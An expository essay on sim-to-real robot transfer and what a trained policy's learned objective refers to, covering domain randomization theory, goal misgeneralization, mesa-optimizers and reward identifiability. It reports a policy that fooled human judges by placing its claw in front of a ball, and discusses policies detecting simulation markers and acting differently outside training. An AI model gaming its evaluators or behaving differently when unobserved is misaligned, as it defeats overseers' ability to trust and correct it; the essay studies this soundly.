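# Sim-to-real transfer as evidence about what learned objectives refer to

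## Training in simulation, and what it means for a goal to refer to something

In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a robot's control software in a computer simulation and then run it on physical hardware. This often works. Robot arms trained only on simulated objects can handle solid ones, and legged robots trained on simulated ground can walk outdoors. Engineers use the method because simulated practice costs less than practice on hardware. It also bears on the AI safety question of what a trained system's goal is about. The software learned its job in a world made of numbers in a computer's memory and still does that job where those numbers no longer exist, so on the face of it, its goal was never about the numbers.

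### Why robots learn in simulators

Physical practice is slow and expensive, and falls can cause damage. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, report that gathering roughly 130,000 demonstrations for the robot-control model RT-1 took 17 months and 13 robots. A team that simulated thousands of copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal in parallel taught it to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and what it learned worked on the physical robot.

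The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical world that can make transferred software fail. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of them. Most simulators treat solid bodies as perfectly rigid. They rarely model the battery, so a simulated motor doesn't weaken as the voltage drops. Their shortcuts for computing contact can produce forces that no physical object would exert. Such forces are simulator artefacts, features with no counterpart in the physical world, and training can produce software that scores well by exploiting them and then fails on hardware. Transfer can still succeed without closing the reality gap if the software copes with the differences. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well the same software does in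 the simulator and on the robot.

Domain randomization is among the most popular ways of coping with differences between the simulator and the physical world. Engineers vary the simulator's physics or appearance between training episodes, changing friction, mass, time delays, textures or lighting, so that the software cannot rely on any one setting. They hope the physical world then falls within the range of conditions the software can handle. In an early demonstration that He and Xu describe, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on synthetic images with randomized textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Randomization protects only against variation in the parameters that engineers chose to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives this limit as a reason to test transfer directly. There is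 also a formal treatment of what randomization removes from the trained software and what it leaves in.

### Reward, policy and learned objective

The trained software is a policy, a function that turns what a system has observed so far into its next action. The reward is the score that training uses to select a policy. In the standard formalism, which Aljalbout and colleagues set out, the world at time t is in a state sₜ and the robot takes an action aₜ. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ) over time, where R is the reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

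R takes the state as input. In a simulator, the state is a set of exact numbers held in memory by the physics engine, the component that computes motion. The policy usually gets only camera images and other sensor readings. Some simulated rewards use data that a physical robot could not supply, such as an exact record of every collision. A policy that is simply a trained network does not need the reward after training, and the physical robot may have no reward at all, so whatever keeps it on task there has to be in the policy.

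A learned objective is the outcome that a trained system acts to bring about, insofar as it is right to describe the system as having an objective. It can differ from the outcome that was rewarded. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a door, head for something red, or fail altogether. Seeking doors and seeking red things would have earned the same rewards in training, so we cannot tell from the rewards which goal the agent learned. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in a new environment, of a goal other than the intended one, such as collecting red objects in the new maze. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022)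 stress that it can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that good results alone do not make something an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without trying to. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Training is itself a search of this kind, over possible networks, and it may find a network that runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. No programmer writes down its objective, and training favours whichever objective happened to produce good scores. Asking what a learned optimizer's objective refers to is therefore asking about a real part of the system, though a policy that reaches for blocks may have no such part.

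Under a looser test, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its score is how much better we can predict its moves by assuming that it is after the cheese, with imperfect skill, than by tossing a coin. The average log-probability of the mouse's actual move is −0.50 under that assumption and −0.69 under the coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Any system also scores zero with respect to an outcome that it cannot affect.

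Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such score is objective. They argue that it measures how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and so depends heavily on the choice of model. One of their objections applies directly to simulated training. They ask how an observer could tell whether a system is directed towards a goal described by a list of conditions or towards a second goal that adds one more condition. The mouse might be after cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or cheese only in this grid. Such worries have led some researchers to look beyond behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, adds probes of a model's internal representations.

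The objection weakens any claim that a policy has exactly one correct goal description. It is less of a problem for a modest working standard, under which a policy has an objective if ascribing one predicts its behavior in unfamiliar situations better than a record of its past reactions would. A robot arm that changes course when someone moves the target meets this standard, at least in the situations where people have tested it, while an arm that replays one fixed movement does not.

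### One block, four readings

Suppose a robot arm has a camera and a touch sensor in its gripper, and its designers train it entirely in simulation to reach a block. The physics engine stores the positions of the block and gripper as coordinates, and the reward is 1 when the two are less than a centimetre apart and 0 otherwise. The designers then copy the policy onto a physical arm and put a wooden block on the table, and the arm reaches the block.

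An objective refers to whatever it is about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) says that an agent's goals may involve anything from its own inputs and outputs to distant physical objects. For the arm, four readings are worth distinguishing.

On the most literal reading, the arm's objective is to make one position stored in the physics engine match another, which is what the reward measured. The policy never received these coordinates, but a system can have an objective about something it only infers. On hardware, no engine is running, so the physical arm cannot affect the outcome and must score zero for this objective by MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

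The objective could instead be a pattern of camera readings, an image in which the gripper covers the block. In practice, a policy can produce the right image without achieving the physical result. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that human judges rewarded for grabbing a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. This case differs from the block-reaching arm because the judges were fooled, so the reward itself favoured the appearance of a grasp. But it shows that a policy can be very good at producing an image.

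A simulated block and a wooden block share the abstract feature "block". The feature "block in a simulator" adds a condition that excludes the wooden block.

An experimenter can tell these apart by running one more test after the runs in simulation and on hardware. Back in the simulator, the experimenter feeds the camera a false image in which the gripper already rests on the block. The block is actually elsewhere, and the touch sensor registers nothing.

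| What the objective is about | In simulation | On hardware | False image, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coordinate in the physics engine | Reaches the block | Has nothing to pursue; stops or moves erratically | Keeps searching |
| A pattern of camera readings | Reaches the block | Reaches the block, if the physical camera yields a similar enough pattern | Stops |
| The abstract feature "block" | Reaches the block | Reaches the block | Keeps searching |
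| "Block in a simulator" | Reaches the block | Ignores the wooden block | Keeps searching |

Ordinary behaviour in the simulator does not help us choose among the four candidates. Success on hardware counts against the engine coordinate and "block in a simulator", while persistence under the false image counts against the camera pattern. Only "block" predicts both results. A standard demonstration of sim-to-real transfer provides only the hardware result, so even on a generous view it does not rule out the camera pattern.

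The table also depends on two assumptions that may not hold in practice. The hardware column assumes that the policy responds to the difference between a simulator and a laboratory. This requires a simulation marker, meaning any observable sign of whether a system is in a simulation, and a policy that uses it. Otherwise, an arm whose objective was "block in a simulator" would still reach for the wooden block, as would an arm that treated the camera image as a guide to engine coordinates that no longer exist. The false-image column assumes that training taught the policy to weigh touch against sight. With the camera alone, all four readings predict that the arm stops.

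### The inference from transfer

The closest published statement of the idea is in Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo expects capable agents to abstract away the differences between things that are alike at a high level, so an agent trained in simulation might carry its attitudes towards simulated objects over to their real-world counterparts. Ngo asks the reader to imagine being pulled out of a simulation into a similar outer world, where most people would presumably still want good food and fulfilling relationships.

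Ngo and colleagues later gave a reason based on machine learning. They think that a policy that copes with situations unlike its training does so because it has learned robust high-level representations, and that its goals are then likely to be framed in the same terms. Their example is InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English that also followed instructions in French. They add that training may favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, training should favour "block" over "block in a simulator".

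Applied to the robot arm, and put as strongly as it can be, the inference runs as follows.

1. Training selected the policy using simulated episodes only, and the simulator's physics and appearance varied widely between them.
2. On hardware, with no further training, the policy competently brings about the same kind of outcome, and it recovers when somebody moves the block. Crediting it with an objective there is reasonable.
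3. A single objective that explains the behaviour in both settings is a better explanation than two unrelated ones.
4. The engine's coordinates do not exist on hardware, no fixed pattern of camera readings went with success across the varied episodes, and a wooden block is not a block in a simulator.
5. The policy's sensors carried enough information to distinguish hardware from simulation, so a policy whose objective was confined to the simulator would have behaved differently on hardware.
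6. The feature "block" is present in both settings, and it is the simplest candidate that remains.

Conclusion: the learned objective refers to the abstract feature "block", and not to a variable of the simulator.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which is also the easiest to doubt. Information can be present in a camera image without affecting what a policy does, and domain randomization trains policies to ignore much of what would reveal a simulator. The part of premise 4 about camera readings is also weaker than it looks. Varied textures rule out a single fixed image, but not a looser visual pattern that all the training images shared.

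The discussion beneath Ngo's essay also gives a reason for doubt about simplicity. A person who wants a coffee does not order ten to raise the chance of getting one by one percentage point. According to one reply, this is because concepts are contextual, so ordinary goals apply within familiar bounds and lapse outside them. If trained systems form goals in that way, "block" without any restriction may not be the simple default. The restriction would come with the concept, and removing it would take extra training.

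### Why it matters what the objective is about

A sandbox is a closed computing environment in which people train, test or use an AI. Suppose a company wants an AI service to design bridges in a sandbox, where engineers inspect the designs and copy the good ones. The AI would have a sandbox-confined goal if its objective concerned only states of the sandbox. A narrow service with such a goal might have no reason to seek money or influence in the outside world. Some proposals for safe AI aim to build systems of this kind.

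The inference from transfer counts against the simple version of that plan. If training in simulation tends to produce objectives about blocks in general, then training on simulated bridges would tend to produce an objective about bridges in general, and keeping the training inside a sandbox would not limit that objective to simulated bridges. A robotics company wants this kind of generalization, because an arm whose objective was only about simulated blocks would be useless to it.

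The robot evidence may not extend to more capable systems. An arm can reach for a block without representing the fact that it is in a simulator, and a policy with no such representation could hardly have "block in a simulator" as its objective. More capable systems can represent that fact, and Ngo and colleagues expect them to detect differences between simulated and real settings and use those differences when choosing actions. Such systems could therefore have objectives that refer only to things in the simulator.

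## What randomized training removes from a policy and what it leaves

When engineers randomize a simulator, a policy loses reward if it depends on anything that varies between episodes. It is not penalized for depending on what stays the same, including the fact that every episode is simulated. So randomization can remove many details of the simulator from a policy and still allow an objective that applies only in simulation. Two accounts of the method, from 1997 and 2021, explain successful transfer quite differently, but neither rules out such an objective.

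### Two conditions for transfer

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) explained when a policy from a crude simulator should work on a robot, twenty years before Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on randomized images. The policies were small neural networks that were evolved rather than trained. A program scores a population of networks on a task, breeds new networks from the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. This was slow on physical robots. One team needed 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance in a small wheeled robot.

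A simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately. Jakobi therefore asks the designer to choose a base set, the interactions between robot and environment that the task needs, such as an infrared sensor's response to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its base set aspects. Anything else in the simulation that a policy could come to depend on is an implementation aspect, an artefact that exists because the simulation needs some stand-in for what it doesn't model.

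A single sensor reading can have both base set and implementation aspects. Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator still has to return a particular value, perhaps 7 every time. The range is a base set aspect, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect, and a policy that relied on getting a 7 would probably fail on the robot.

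Jakobi calls a policy base set exclusive if its behaviour depends on base set aspects alone. A policy is base set robust if it can still do the task when the simulator has modelled those aspects somewhat wrongly. Together the two properties are enough for transfer, where transfer means that the robot reliably does the task, not that it moves exactly as it did in simulation. The method for producing them has three steps:

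1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and build a simulation that models it.
2. Vary every implementation aspect at random from trial to trial, by so much that no policy can score reliably unless it ignores them all.
3. Vary every base set aspect at random from trial to trial, by enough to cover the simulator's inaccuracies but not by so much that no successful policy evolves.

Randomized training has to vary the simulator between trials, because noise that is always present is one more feature a policy can depend on. In earlier experiments, policies evolved to use such noise and then failed on the robot. A sensor might instead be noisy in one trial, steady in the next and stuck at a high value in another. Each network's score is an average over several trials, so a network that depends on one version of the sensor does badly overall.

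Randomization works only if there is "nothing that all instances of a particular implementation aspect have in common". Jakobi concedes that designers may find this very hard to ensure. The method assumes that controllers will evolve to ignore an erratic feature much more easily than to exploit whatever regularity remains in it.

### Three robots

Jakobi first tried the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot about 6 cm across with eight infrared sensors. The robot had to drive up the stem of a T-shaped maze, pass a light on its left or right, and turn at the junction towards the side where the light had been. The simulation replaced the maze with two separate straight corridors. The simulated robot drove down the first, and then the program turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second.

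The simulation wrongly placed a solid wall behind the robot, where a physical maze has the opening that the robot has just come through. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so they were at their maximum in some trials, low in some and random in others. Jakobi also varied the width of the corridors, the length of the lit stretch and the robot's starting angle between trials. Evolution took about 1,000 generations, or four hours of computing. Jakobi then loaded a network onto the physical robot, which completed the task in all 60 trials. Twenty of these trials took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors were all 13 to 23 cm wide.

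The next robot was a camera on a motorized gantry, which moved as if it were a small wheeled vehicle. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square, under lamps that flashed at different frequencies. Earlier networks, which had evolved on the physical machine, were about 80 per cent reliable in steady light and failed completely under the flashing lamps. Jakobi modelled almost nothing about the light. In simulation, a pixel returned a value between 14 and 15 if it pointed at either shape, between 0 and 13 if it pointed at bare wall, and between 0 and 15 if it pointed at the floor or ceiling. The way values varied within these ranges changed between trials. On the physical gantry, the evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when it was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left. One of the five failures happened while the experimenter's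 body blocked the light.

These are good results for such crude simulations, though the tasks were small. They do not show what the networks' objectives were. The gantry network took its input from eight pixels, and every trial offered one triangle and one square. Any rule that used those pixels to tell the two shapes apart would have scored as well as a rule about triangles. The network might have responded to any white patch with a slanting edge, for example. Exclusivity limits what a policy's behaviour depends on, but a policy that depends only on real features of the world can still have a pattern in its own camera image as its objective.

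Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* also describes a walking robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Its simulation was accurate only for good walking. It did not properly model legs colliding, legs pulling against each other or the robot's belly dragging on the ground, and a leg in the air still added a little to the robot's speed. But the score penalized losing balance and dragging the belly, and the fastest way to move in the simulator was to lift every leg that was swinging the wrong way, which is also a good way to walk on solid ground. Successful networks therefore walked in ways that the simulation modeled accurately.

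Jakobi added no random variation to make these networks robust or to make them ignore artefacts. He reports that the physical robot still walked reliably under the evolved networks' control, turning away from obstacles and backing away from things it bumped into, but he gives no success counts. So a policy can transfer without having learned to disregard the simulator's errors, because it may never enter the situations where those errors occur.

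### A proof that transfer can work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) proves that randomized training can succeed without any training on a physical system. The policy in the proof identifies which environment it is in.

The simulator can be modeled as a set of decision problems. Each has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each action in each state, an episode length of H steps, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The problems differ only in their transition probabilities, which depend on hidden parameters such as friction or wind speed. At the start of each training episode, the simulator picks one problem at random without identifying it to the policy. The physical world, W, is assumed to be one of the problems in the set.

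The policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. Let V(π, M) be the total reward that policy π can expect in problem M. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest average of V(π, M) over the whole set, which leaves aside whether practical training gets there. They then measure

Gap(π) = V(best policy for W, W) − V(π, W).

This gap is how much less reward π earns in the physical world than a policy made for that world. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the gap cannot exceed H. It differs from the performance gap discussed earlier, which compares one policy's results in two places.

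The easiest case is a finite set of N problems in which any two can be told apart by taking some action in some state, because the probabilities of what happens next differ by at least a fixed amount. The proof goes as follows.

1. Construct a simple comparison policy. It goes to the states where the problems differ, tries the revealing actions repeatedly, and eliminates the problems that fit the outcomes badly. When one problem is left, it follows the best policy for that problem.
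2. This policy loses reward mainly while it is testing. Let C be the most that it loses in any problem in the set.
3. The trained policy has the highest average reward, so its average loss is no greater than the comparison policy's, and is therefore at most C.
4. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in any single problem is at most N × C. The physical world is one of these problems.

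How fast the loss can grow depends on the set:

| Problems in the set | Extra condition | Bound on the loss over H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Any two differ detectably somewhere | Grows like log³ H |
| Finitely many | None | Grows roughly like √H |
| Infinitely many | Training has a real chance of drawing a problem close to the physical world, and the policy's expected reward changes smoothly nearby | Grows roughly like √H, plus a term for the remaining mismatch |

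With a bound of √H, making an episode a hundred times longer raises the total loss about tenfold, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also proved that when the problems need not be distinguishable, no policy can do better than order √H in the worst case.

All these bounds require that the policy can get from any state to any other in a limited expected number of steps. An early mistake then wastes time but can always be undone. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The condition fails, for example, when a robot can knock a block off the table and nobody is there to put it back.

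The theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that known bounds of this kind all need at least a finite set of actions, whereas most robots can set their motors to any value in a range. For continuous control, *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomization with a well-chosen distribution matches the best possible long-run rate of improvement for a standard class of linear systems.

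### Ignoring the environment or identifying it

The policy in this proof needs memory, because a single observation may not be enough to identify the problem. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A quantity x changes according to xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ, where u is the controller's input and a is 1.1 in one system and −1.1 in the other. The controller has to keep x from growing.

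Suppose the push depends only on the current value, so that uₜ = k·xₜ. Then xₜ₊₁ = (a + k)·xₜ, and x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. But the rule uₜ = −0.21·xₜ₋₁, which uses the previous value, stabilizes both systems. When a = 1.1, successive values settle into having the same sign, so the push opposes the current value. When a = −1.1, the signs settle into alternating, so the push has the same sign as the current value, as stabilizing that system requires. The rule adapts to a without containing an estimate of it, because the previous value carries information about a.

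*Physical AI* draws the same distinction between policies that perform well under every condition and adaptive policies that infer the current condition from recent history. Many policies trained with randomization, including the one OpenAI trained to control a robot hand, have memory and so could adapt in this way.

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy would ideally ignore variation in appearance and adjust to variation in physics. Their experiments, all in simulation, show that randomizing appearance does not guarantee that a policy will ignore it. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart from images, with background colours drawn from half of the full colour range. The agents' scores varied greatly with background colour, which Slaoui and colleagues took as a sign that the agents had learned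 different policies for different colours. The networks' internal representations also differed by colour.

Slaoui and colleagues got better results by training on a white background alone and adding a penalty whenever a change of background colour altered the network's internal features. These agents scored consistently well across colours they had not practised on. So a policy trained on random colours may still recognize the colour and respond differently to each one. Jakobi expected networks to find it easier to ignore an erratic feature, but they do not always ignore it.

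This bears on premise 5 of the inference from transfer, that a policy with an objective confined to the simulator would have behaved differently on hardware. An adaptive policy fits this premise better than one that ignores its surroundings, because it adjusts its behaviour to them, so its success on hardware is somewhat stronger evidence. But it was trained to detect properties like friction and weight. With a physical table, it will probably act as it would in the closest simulated conditions, without detecting that the table is physical.

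Failure to transfer would also be ambiguous. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops policies that stop when they detect that they have left their training conditions. Such a policy might halt on hardware only because the conditions were unfamiliar, which would look just like having an objective confined to the simulator.

### Fitting the randomization to real data

So far the designer has chosen the range of variation by judgement, and a bad choice can harm the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may become overly cautious, even on the robot it was intended for. Implausible combinations of settings can also teach it to ignore things it should respond to.

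Offline domain randomization uses recordings from the physical system to choose the range of simulator parameters. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) analyse a version in which each recording consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. Before policy training begins, an algorithm looks for the distribution over simulator parameters that makes these recordings most probable, and training then draws its simulators from that distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution narrows to the true parameters as the recordings accumulate.

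One condition is that the recordings contain enough information to distinguish between parameter settings. If several settings predict the same outcomes for every recorded action, more recordings of the same kind can only narrow the estimate to that group. For instance, recordings of a robot that has only pushed its block across a dry table may be compatible with many guesses about how the block slides on a wet one.

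Fickinger and colleagues also tightened the older bound for distinguishable problems, so that it grows like log H instead of log³ H. For the case where the physical world is not in the set, they added a penalty of 4H²Δ to the bound on the loss. Here Δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the fitted model's predictions and what the physical world does, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can never exceed H, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below 1/(4H). For an episode of 1,000 steps, the worst-case mismatch must be below 0.00025.

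### The shared reward is a premise

The 2025 work relaxes the assumption that the physical world is in the set, but it still assumes the simulator and the physical world have the same states and reward. Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to rewards that vary with the hidden parameters. Even then, the physical world's reward would have to be among those in the set.

Citing these theorems as proof that a policy's goal stays the same on hardware would therefore be circular. The theorems assume that the same scoring rule applies in simulation and in the physical world, and they establish that a policy with the highest average reward in simulation will also collect nearly the maximum reward in the physical world. They do not show which learned objective, if any, leads the policy to collect that reward.

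The assumption about states also rules out the most troublesome possibility, that every state includes a label the policy can read, 1 for simulated and 0 for physical. The label would be 1 throughout training, but the physical world would begin in a state labelled 0. No training episode reaches such a state, so the physical world would not belong to the set and the theorem would not apply.

Training would not determine what the policy does there either. If the policy with the highest average reward is changed to do nothing whenever the label is 0, its average reward in training stays the same, so it is still a best policy by the theorem's definition. On hardware, it may collect no reward. The extension by Fickinger and colleagues does not rule this out, since it also assumes a common starting state.

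Physical robots have no such label, but a sign that the scene is simulated could serve the same purpose. Shadows that are slightly too regular would be enough if a policy had learned to detect them.

### Five objects on a table

In an invented example, a simulated robot arm faces five objects: a block, a ball, a cup, a cone and a ring. Each has a different colour, and the block is always red. The reward is 1 if the arm reaches the block and 0 otherwise. Three policies pursue their objectives perfectly. One reaches the block, one reaches whatever is red, and one reaches the block only if it is in a simulation. All three score 1 in every episode, so their rewards can't be used to tell them apart.

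The engineers now randomly shuffle the five colours among the five objects before each episode. The block is red in one episode out of five, so the policy that reaches for red things averages 0.2. Training will select against it but not against the other two policies, which still score 1.

| Learned objective | Simulation, block always red | Simulation, colours shuffled | Physical table, colours shuffled |
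|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reach the red object | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reach the block only if simulated | 1 | 1 | 0, if the policy can tell |

Even if the engineers varied shapes, lighting, friction and camera angle, the same behavior would satisfy both "reach the block" and "reach the block only if simulated" throughout training. The two objectives differ only when the arm is outside a simulation, which never happens in training. In Jakobi's terms, being simulated is an implementation aspect that does not meet the condition for randomization to work, because all its instances have something in common.

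Randomization can still make the restricted objective harder to act on, because shadows, textures and sensor noise are no longer reliable signs of a simulator once they vary. But a policy that found a sign the engineers had not varied could use it without losing reward in training.

The reward does not favor one of these goals over the other, so something else must determine which one the policy learns, such as the network's structure, its starting weights or the preference for simple goals that Ngo and colleagues suggested. These factors may well favor "reach the block", because training puts little pressure on an arm to learn the distinction between simulated and physical objects if it has never needed it. But that is a claim about how networks generalize, and it does not follow from the theory of randomization.

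Physical practice would directly separate the two policies' scores. If one training episode in ten took place on a physical table, and the policy could distinguish those episodes from simulated ones, the restricted policy would average 0.9 and the unrestricted one 1. Some engineers already mix the two kinds of data for practical reasons. *Physical AI* describes a study of pushing tasks in which mixing simulated and real data throughout training worked better than training in simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. But some condition would still hold in every episode. If all the physical practice took place in one laboratory, "reach the block only in simulation or in this laboratory" would also score 1.

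## Why matching behaviour does not settle what a goal is about

"Reach the block" and "reach the block only if simulated" earn the same reward in every simulated episode, so training can't distinguish between them. People who watch the finished policy have the same problem in reverse, because they have to infer the goal from what the arm does. Computer scientists have worked out precisely which goals are consistent with the observed behaviour. For decades, philosophers have debated the older question of whether anything besides behaviour could single out one of those goals, often using the example of a frog that snaps at flies.

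### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Take a finite set of states and a discount factor γ. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P_π be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the policy π, and P_a the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. Then π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

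(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows π. The inequality means that no single departure from π, in any state, would raise the agent's expected total discounted reward.

Many lists R pass this test. As Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the list with zero in every entry always passes. If an agent values nothing, no action is worse for it than any other, so whatever the observer sees it do is consistent with that list.

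An arm trained in simulation may reach for a wooden block even if its objective concerns only simulated blocks, which weakens the inference from transfer. Under that objective, every outcome on a physical table has the same value, so reaching for the block is as good as stopping. To predict that the arm would ignore the block, we need a further assumption, such as that the objective penalises movement.

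Rewards can also look quite different and still recommend the same actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways in which this happens. The best known is potential shaping, which replaces a reward R₁ with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′, and Φ is any function of the state that equals zero where the episode ends. In a small example, the gripper can be far from the block, near it or touching it. Touching the block ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 when the gripper is near and 0 otherwise.

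| Move | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Near to touching | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Stay near | 0 | 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Near to far | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Stay far | 0 | 0 |

The best behaviour is the same under the original and reshaped rewards, even though the reshaped one seems to describe another goal. It rewards the arm for getting near the block and gives nothing for touching it. From far away, the direct route earns a total of 0.9 under either reward, after discounting the second step. From nearby, touching the block at once earns 0.1 more than waiting for one step under either reward. The totals are 1 and 0.9 under the original reward, and 0 and −0.1 under the reshaped one.

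Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states and discount factor. Testing an optimal agent's behaviour therefore could not show whether its own reward was the original or the shaped one. The difference would hardly matter for safety, because the two rewards never lead to different choices. The example is mainly a reason not to infer what a goal is about from a formula.

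Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited observation of a policy does not constrain at all the rewards for events that cannot occur in the observed environment. For someone who has watched a policy only in simulation, those events include everything that could happen on a physical table.

### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is representational, where different reward values lead to the same choices in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second. The second is experimental, where two goals differ but the environments tried so far have not revealed the difference.

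In their example of the second kind, an agent in a grid with walls takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is worth a little too and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is worth something. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

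Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 grids in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even with the best one, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5. But if experimenters can build any environment on a fixed set of states, the number of experiments they need for a given precision grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

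A run on hardware is a new maze in this sense, and it can rule goals out. Suppose that a push in the simulator lands the block on a target half the time and knocks it off the table half the time. Reward A gives 1 for the target and 0 for a fall, and reward B gives 0 for the target and 1 for a fall. A push is worth 0.5 on average under both, so if leaving the block alone is worth 0.3, pushing is better under both. The physical table has more friction, and nine pushes in ten land the block on the target. A push is now worth 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so pushing is still better under A, but leaving the block alone is better under B.

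Skalse and colleagues prove a general version and name sim-to-real transfer as a case it covers. Where an action's transition probabilities differ between the simulator and the hardware, a reward can fit the simulator perfectly and still assign any average value to that action on the hardware. The result holds only if rewards can vary with the outcome of an action, not just with the current state and the action.

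If the arm keeps pushing on the physical table, that is therefore evidence against B and every other goal that matched A only under the simulator's physics. Transfer excludes a large class of goals this way. But "block" and "block in a simulator" differ in which of the two worlds counts, not in physics.

In the usual demonstration, the arm can choose only between a wooden block and nothing. Amin and Singh's method for comparing two states suggests a better test, in which one action keeps the agent in its current state and the other moves it to the second state. For the arm, the switch might be a button that swaps its camera feed between the table and the simulator. An arm that could tell the feeds apart, and whose objective concerned only simulated blocks, would press the button to get back to the simulator.

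### Reality as one more simulation

A policy's next action depends only on what it has observed and done: aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The formula has no term for what the policy's objective refers to. If the hardware produces a history that could also have come up in training, the policy outputs the same action as it would have in training.

So all four readings of the block-reaching arm can predict success on hardware, even the least plausible one, the engine coordinate. A policy that had learned to estimate the block's coordinates from simulated images would also estimate them from an image of a wooden block and send the gripper there. No engine is running, but no observation reveals this. The arm would succeed on the table as a by-product of aiming at something that no longer exists.

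Domain randomization makes such a history more likely. A policy trained this way may in effect treat reality as another simulated episode with slightly odd friction and unfamiliar lighting, and it does not need a concept of the physical world to work there.

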